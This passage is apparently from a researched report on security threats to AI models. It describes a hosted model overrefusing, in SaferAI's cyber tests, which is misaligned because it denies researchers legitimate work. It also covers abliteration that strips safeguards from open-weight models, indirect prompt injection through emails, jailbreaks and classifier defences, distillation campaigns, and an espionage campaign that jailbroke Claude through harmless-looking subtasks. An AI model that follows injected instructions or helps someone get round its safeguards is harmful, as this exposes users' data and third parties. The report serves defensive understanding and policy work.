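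On October 20, the hackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the novelty was the victim's having AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were familiar, and Segal said none of them required a model: a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords, excessive permissions and a poisoned package manager, the program developers use to install other people's code.

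Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. The point about AI tools holds regardless, because companies give these tools access to files, messages and other machines to make them useful, and an intruder who takes over a tool gains the same access. Segal thinks Binance is the first large publicly recorded incident to involve this danger, so it is too early to judge how common it will become.

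Companies that install software can do much to prevent these attacks. Segal advises running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use. Employers should also promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running something suspicious during a job interview, because reporting it may mean admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. Publishers and distribution sites can sign files and keep a record of versions, which RAND recommends in every phase of the life cycle.

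### Using somebody else's access

Criminals who can't get the weights of a hosted model may take over a customer's account instead. They can then use the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name, which undermines any checks the developer made when the customer signed up. They can also sell access to people the developer has banned.

In early 2025, Microsoft said that a criminal network had gathered customers' credentials from public websites, used them to access AI services, and resold that access with instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft sued and cut off the network's access. It identified alleged members in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, so no single country's police could have arrested them all.

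Stolen access to a model is much less valuable than stolen weights. The thief's queries still pass through the developer's filters, and the customer whose account was stolen may notice unexpected charges. The developer can also cancel the account at any time, which cuts off anyone who bought the access from the thief.

That protection disappears when the victim runs an open-weight model on its own server. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) describes research that found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' security controls. Criminals could easily commandeer them to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. In hundreds of cases, someone had already removed the model's safeguards. The main defence is the server's owner, who is unlikely to be monitoring it closely if they have left it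 exposed.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Attackers do not need to steal a model if its developer has published the weights. As with a stolen copy, the only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, which anyone can weaken with further fine-tuning. Another method, "abliteration", edits the weights directly to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. The resulting model keeps most of its abilities and answers requests that the original would refuse.

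Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards. Some users presumably just dislike refusals, but Casper also reports that people who make sexual images of children favour open models because the models run offline and nobody moderates the output.

Removing safeguards is also cheap. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the Chinese developer Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, Vonk (2026) puts the cost for that model at about $1,200. The figure is only a rough indication, but even ten times as much would be trivial next to the cost of training.

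Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. According to Casper, choosing training data more carefully to limit the harmful material a model learns has improved resistance to tampering roughly tenfold. But current techniques still withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. A step is one round of adjusting the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can take thousands.

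A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and decide whether the model is safe to publish without them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls the approach sensible but points out that OpenAI was judging itself, against a standard that shifts whenever another developer releases a stronger model. Hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss, modified to suppress refusals, have since appeared. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without a comparable evaluation.

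Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. Tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, seem to contradict each other. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, even when they used publicly known jailbreaks.

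The rest of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests an explanation. The assessment's 30 malicious requests each stated a harmful purpose. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but stated no harmful purpose, and the model never refused. CAISI didn't test any version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

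SaferAI's comparison also shows that strong safeguards can block legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI's safety researchers couldn't finish the cyber test on it. A company checking its own network for weaknesses might well have the same problem.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In mid-2026, open models were months behind closed ones. AISI and CAISI each estimated the gap by finding the closed model that performed most like a given open one and comparing their release dates. If the gap were years, stripped safeguards would matter less, because defenders would have had more time to prepare for what the models can do.

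| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, specific cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK, specific cyber skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| US, cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US, all subjects tested | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

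In AISI's earlier tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, the gap in cyber skills was 6 to 10 months. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence than the skills result because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company. Open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at one simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

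The gap varies a good deal around the average. ExploitBench tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In July, US and UK government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it about 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that the alarm over open models may be greater than the threat warrants.

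GLM-5.3 has since weakened that argument. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier but declined to release publicly, did so in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai with a commercial interest in closed models. But CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so Anthropic's tests are not the only evidence that it is unusually strong.

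### The dispute over open weights

There are also good arguments for open models. Hospitals, banks and governments can run them on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and can adapt them to their needs. The supplier can't change or withdraw them later. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to the weights. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, credited open weights with bringing less wealthy researchers into the field and reducing a few large companies' control of the market. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks preventing the concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

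Both sides can argue from security, because the abilities that help an attacker find flaws also help a defender fix them, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is a benefit of delaying wider release, although the flaws still have to be fixed once they are found. But this approach also leaves a private company to decide who counts as trusted, and a small firm or a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

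The predicted wave of attacks has not shown up in public so far. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released, and he argues that this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This evidence should count only a little, because a month is a short time and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly when the attacker ran it privately.

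The October 2026 CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contains two criticisms. The criticism about oversight is correct for any copy running on private hardware. The one about manipulation is more complicated. People with the weights can certainly manipulate the model, but when CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as someone's agent, none of the publicly known attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 did hold out for fewer rounds than US closed models against attacks designed specifically for it.

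*Media Monitor* contrasts Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is more cautious. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They disagree partly about how much harm a freely available model adds when attackers already have other tools, and nobody has measured that well.

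*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing for openness where society can manage the risks and for investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Z.ai tried a version of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. By early September, anyone could download the weights.

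Once that delay ended, nobody could keep the model from the public. Hugging Face can delete stripped copies and cloud companies can refuse to host them, but neither can remove copies from private machines. The decision to publish belonged to Z.ai, a company in Beijing. A foreign government could test the model, as the United States did, and restrict its use at home, but it had no authority to make Z.ai wait longer.

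## Attacks through queries: prompt injection, jailbreaks and distillation

At the inference stage, an attacker may need only a way to give a running model an input, such as a chatbot account or, in some cases, an email, a web page or a sticker. The attacker does not have to steal or alter the model's weights. Attempts therefore require few resources and are easy to repeat. On a hosted service, they are also easier to notice than poisoned data, because every query passes through servers that the provider controls.

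### Altered road signs

The oldest attacks of this kind target predictive systems. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their image classifier then labelled it a speed limit sign in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. They attacked a research classifier, though, and a commercial self-driving car may have maps and other sensors to fall back on.

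A person would still recognise the sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple account of why a model might not in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score. If m is the average size of the weights, the total rises by

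ε × m × n

Nobody can see a change of ε in a single pixel, but an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so the combined effect can be large enough to change the model's answer. Real networks are more complicated than this, but similar enough for such attacks to work.

### Prompt injection: data and instructions in one channel

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Developers can mark which text came from whom, and train the model to give some sources priority. But the model learns how to use those marks from training, so it can use them wrongly when the text is unfamiliar.

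Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

In direct prompt injection, the attackers themselves type the text that overrides the developer's instructions. In December 2023, for example, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar.

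In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions somewhere the model will read them while working for someone else. Suppose Maya asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's emails. The assistant's software combines its developer's instructions, Maya's request and ten new emails into one long text and passes it to the model. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking AI assistants to end their summaries with a fact about penguins. The model may treat that sentence as part of the email, or it may follow it as an instruction and add the fact to Maya's summary. The attack doesn't require Maya to do anything careless or the stranger to have an account with the company that runs the assistant.

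The worst an assistant that only writes summaries can do is produce a misleading one. But if Maya's assistant can also search her mailbox and send messages, the same confusion could lead it to forward a bank statement to the stranger. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of data theft, but each helps make an email assistant useful.

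In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An outsider could have used a single email to extract internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### How often injections succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues ran in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or roughly one in 30, succeeded.

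That sounds low, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 30 chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 97% chance in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because people reuse what worked last time and some rules are easier to break than others. The competition's results were still consistent with this estimate, as nearly all the agents broke most of the rules they were tested on within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

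Published defences often look better than they are, because their developers test them against old attacks. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 are consistent with this result, since only tailored hijacking attacks made headway.

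Some products have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that injected text succeeded against its browser-using agent in 23.6% of tests without special defences and 11.2% with them. Three months later, it reported that attacks on a newer model with stronger defences succeeded about 1% of the time, against an attacker who adapted over many attempts. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic itself called 1% a meaningful risk, and an agent that visits thousands of pages a day for thousands of customers gives attackers many chances.

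Companies that deploy agents can also limit the damage, as they can with a backdoored agent. If Maya's assistant has to show her each message before sending it, she has a chance to stop it from sending the bank statement. But people who approve fifty routine messages a day may stop reading them, so this works best when the assistant asks for approval only for unusual or risky actions.

### Jailbreaks and the effort they take

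In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get something that the model's safeguards are meant to withhold. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but this training produces only a tendency to refuse. It covers a finite set of harmful requests, and people can phrase a request in endless ways, so some phrasings will fall outside what the model has learned to refuse.

Developers have responded by adding more safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan et al., 2026) identifies five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating the model before release to decide how much protection it needs. A jailbreaker who gets past the trained refusals may still be stopped by a filter that checks the answer, or may lose their account afterwards.

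In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much filters can reduce jailbreaks. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples from the list, and used the examples to train two filters, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

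Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Only four of them got through all eight levels, one by using a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any request.

By January 2026, the filters had become much cheaper to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a redesigned system cost a fortieth as much to run as a comparable filter and refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It also held up well in 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. A developer under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a safeguard that costs little and that customers barely notice.

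The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measured effort more directly by comparing two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Seven hours of expert work will put off a casual user, but it is little work for a state or a well-funded criminal group. Anyone who later gets a working jailbreak can use it without repeating that work, at least until the developer finds out and blocks it.

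How well safeguards work depends heavily on the developer and the subject. Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biological and chemical weapons, where even one success could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards against cyber misuse were far weaker than Claude's. A malicious actor who can choose between models will choose the least protected one that can do the job, so strong safeguards at one company protect the public less than its test results suggest.

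### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many queries to a "teacher" model, stores the answers, and fine-tunes a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student picks up whatever abilities the answers demonstrate, which can be many if the developer chooses the questions well. It never receives the teacher's weights and does not become an exact copy.

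Distillation is ordinary and mostly uncontroversial. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and others do it with the owner's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate training method, but objects to competitors using it covertly to get abilities that took someone else much more time and money to develop.

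The owner of a teacher model can train a student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, while an outsider usually gets only the finished text. Outsiders are therefore interested in the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer, because a worked solution teaches a student more than the result alone. The teacher can also write new practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

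### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed nearly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools |
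| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, ran by far the smallest campaign. But the number of exchanges doesn't reliably show how much a company gained, because a few thousand well-chosen reasoning problems may be more useful than a million routine coding questions. The attacks other companies reported that month also varied in scale. Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

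Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The resellers mixed the distillation queries with traffic from unrelated customers, which made the queries harder to detect.

The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number a busy programmer might reach in a month or two. Individual queries also looked innocent, since asking for a carefully reasoned data analysis breaks no safeguard. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by the tens of thousands of near-identical requests for the same narrow ability, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced them to particular companies through internet addresses, technical data attached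 to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic holds the underlying records, so outsiders can't check any of these attributions. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations.

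The figures had grown by September, when Anthropic described five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of those to Alibaba, which it said was training its Qwen models. Another campaign, linked to Moonshot, used Claude to analyse surveillance camera images.

### The US government's advisory

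In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In a September 8 joint advisory on distillation (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of the extraction, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

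The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not just a supplement. Their evidence is mostly the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows that the companies badly wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly points out that Anthropic's figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

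Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. All four Claude models on it were released after R1 first appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems suggest that readers should treat the details with caution, but they don't refute the central accusation, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each supported with their own reports.

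### Replies from Beijing and from Moonshot

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears. It answered none of the allegations about specific companies (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

The commerce ministry replied at greater length on September 9, in a statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral and common technique that American firms also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States.

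An earlier statement from the same ministry, in July, seems inconsistent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which archived it as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The comparison with open Chinese models also leaves out access, since someone who distils a model that its developer has published doesn't need false accounts.

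Moonshot has given the most detailed company reply, about its model Kimi K3, released in mid-July. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited original changes to the model's architecture. OpenAI's Dean Ball, a critic of K3's release, conceded at the time that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites other researchers who saw no evidence for the American claims.

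Kratsios alleged that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded with a joke about a world record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). By Xia's dates, Fable came out on July 1 and Moonshot's K3 on July 15, which would have left the company 15 days to distil Fable and train K3.

Xia's timeline is a good argument against K3 being essentially a copy of Fable, because nobody pre-trains a model of that size in two weeks. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot made no use of Fable. Fine-tuning comes last and takes much less time, and if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a company with accounts already in place can start collecting a new model's answers within a day. Huang's denial also leaves this possibility open, since a model can have an original architecture and still be trained on another model's answers.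 OpenAI later accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The answer depends partly on whether one looks at the training or at how the company got its data.

Theft is the label that fits distillation least well, because the owner keeps the model, the weights never leave the server, and the distiller takes text that the service was built to provide. A prosecutor could argue that the answers reveal trade secrets. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* strongly favours punishing the companies, but still calls it a novel question whether answers collected this way qualify. It describes US law on unauthorised access to computers as a more direct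 fit, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. Charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under either law.

A breach of contract claim is easier to establish. Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions both forbid what it says the companies did. But a contract binds only its parties, so if a reseller opened the accounts, Anthropic would have to show that the Chinese developer was responsible. It would also need a court that could make the developer pay. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2025 that it should criminalize intentional distillation that breaches terms of service, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

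Defenders of the practice can fairly accuse American developers of inconsistency, since those developers trained their own models on internet text, often without asking, and are still fighting copyright suits over it. Elon Musk responded to the February disclosure by accusing Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale". The Just Security article replies that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that tens of thousands of fake accounts involve a deliberate deception that scraping usually doesn't. The remedies do differ, but that doesn't make the scraping fair, and website owners whose terms forbade it may see little difference between the two practices.

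Distillation is best seen as normal practice, and if Anthropic's evidence is sound, the wrong seems to lie in how the companies obtained access. That would be a fairly ordinary commercial wrong, except that the teacher model's safeguards may be lost. A student model trained on millions of coding answers has few refusals in its training data, and Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to inherit the teacher's protections. A responsible developer can train new ones. If the developer doesn't, or if it publishes the weights, somebody may end up with a model that has much of the teacher's ability and few of its safeguards. The evidence for this concern is mostly indirect, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

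### Whether providers can stop distillation

The Just Security article argues that technical defences are little more than triage because banned accounts reappear within hours. Results from later in 2026 are more encouraging. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says one of these methods restricts users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

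A delay at Z.ai may help confirm that the company relied on distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but released only a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. An anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on overseas computing power may delay the model further. If the source is right, the delay is better evidence that Z.ai relied on distillation than the number of its queries, since a company that didn't need the data would not have fallen behind without it.

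Defences can also harm honest customers. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A researcher or start-up with unusually heavy but legitimate use could be mistaken for a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer who was banned outright would at least know that something had gone wrong.

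Providers could catch more campaigns by comparing records, because a company that spreads its queries over several models and cloud platforms may look unremarkable to each provider. The agencies also recommend this, but it requires competitors to share information about their customers, and the resellers, cloud platforms and distillers may all be in different countries.

### The three stages compared

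Attacks through queries leave more traces than poisoned data or a stolen file, at least when a company hosts the model. The provider can often fix the weakness, but it can't take back an email that an agent has already sent or answers that a rival has already stored.

| | Training stage | Deployment stage | Inference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Control of some training data, or of a model that others build on | The stored weights, a site that distributes models, or a customer's credentials; for open-weight models, only a download | An account, or control of something the model will read |
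| **Visibility** | Low, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests | Mixed: a copied file leaves the original in place, but stolen accounts may show unusual use | Fairly high on a hosted service, which can keep logs; low on a private machine |
| **Persistence** | Potentially the life of the model, and of models built on it | Permanent for copied weights; until cancellation for stolen accounts | Often one conversation, but longer if an agent saves the injected text; permanent for distilled data |
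| **Who can repair the damage** | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model; copies already downloaded remain | Nobody, once weights are in other hands; the publisher or site can replace tampered files | Whoever runs the model can update filters and close accounts; nobody can recall leaked data |
| **Effects across borders** | Common, because developers collect text from many countries | Common, because people can copy and run weights anywhere | Common for hosted services; in distillation, teacher and student may be in rival states |

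## What malicious actors have done with AI models

Malicious actors can get a working model through an ordinary account, a jailbreak or a downloaded copy, and use it to harm people who have never used AI. The evidence about that harm comes from recorded incidents, capability tests and forecasts, which news coverage often fails to distinguish. Incident records are usually incomplete because victims and police often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers chose, which may be easier or harder than those in real life. Forecasts are judgements, even when they are expressed as percentages.

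### The counterfactual problem

None of this evidence directly measures how much harm AI has added. If H₁ is the harm people do with AI and H₀ is the harm the same people would have done without it, the added harm is

H₁ − H₀

Investigators can observe only H₁, and usually only part of it.

A count of "AI-enabled" frauds can overstate how many frauds AI added. Suppose a gang used to send 1,000 tailored scam emails a week and defraud two people. With a language model, it sends 10,000 and defrauds 12. A second gang still sends 1,000 emails and defrauds two people, but makes more profit because it uses the model to write the emails and spends less on wages. All 14 frauds would count as AI-enabled, although AI added only ten.

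A company or government needs a different baseline to estimate what blocking a particular model would achieve. Attackers can switch models, so the benefit is only the difference between how much the blocked model helps them and how much the next best one would.

### Cyberattacks

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a few of them.

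The hackers chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They got around its safeguards by making each task look harmless and by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions per target. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

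Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check this account. Even if the account is fully accurate, it is uncertain how much harm AI added. The group relied mostly on standard hacking tools, and a state can hire more hackers. AI probably let a small team attack more organisations at once, but nobody knows how many of them the group would have attacked without it.

A year later, evidence also came from a government agency. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use software, originally built for authorised security testing, that lets a model plan and run an intrusion. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The most prominent of these programs,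 ARTEX, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are fairly easy to detect for now.

AI has still added to the threat, because it can lead to attacks that might never have happened without it, even when the technique is old. The agency also pointed out that an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Such attacks do damage even if they could have been prevented.

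The total number of attacks may have grown more slowly than the number that use AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. This is compatible with the "marked rise" because some AI-assisted attacks will have replaced attacks that people would have made by hand.

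Japan's evidence about AI is weaker, but its numbers are better because companies there must report breaches of personal data to a government commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports of unauthorised access for September and 830 for the first half of October, an increase from about 10 a day to about 52. The total from April 1 to October 16 was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

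The figure of 260 million people affected counts many people more than once, since Japan has only about half that many inhabitants. But the data exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so 830 reports may represent far fewer than 830 separate attacks. It also says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the published figures don't show how many. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers a plausible mechanism, which is that AI has removed the language barrier that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers.

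On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October to attack organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or announce any arrests. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI sees a shift to largely automated attacks and published 102 internet addresses to help defenders recognise them. Other organisations can check those addresses against their own records, but they couldn't check Anthropic's account of 2025 this way.

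### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

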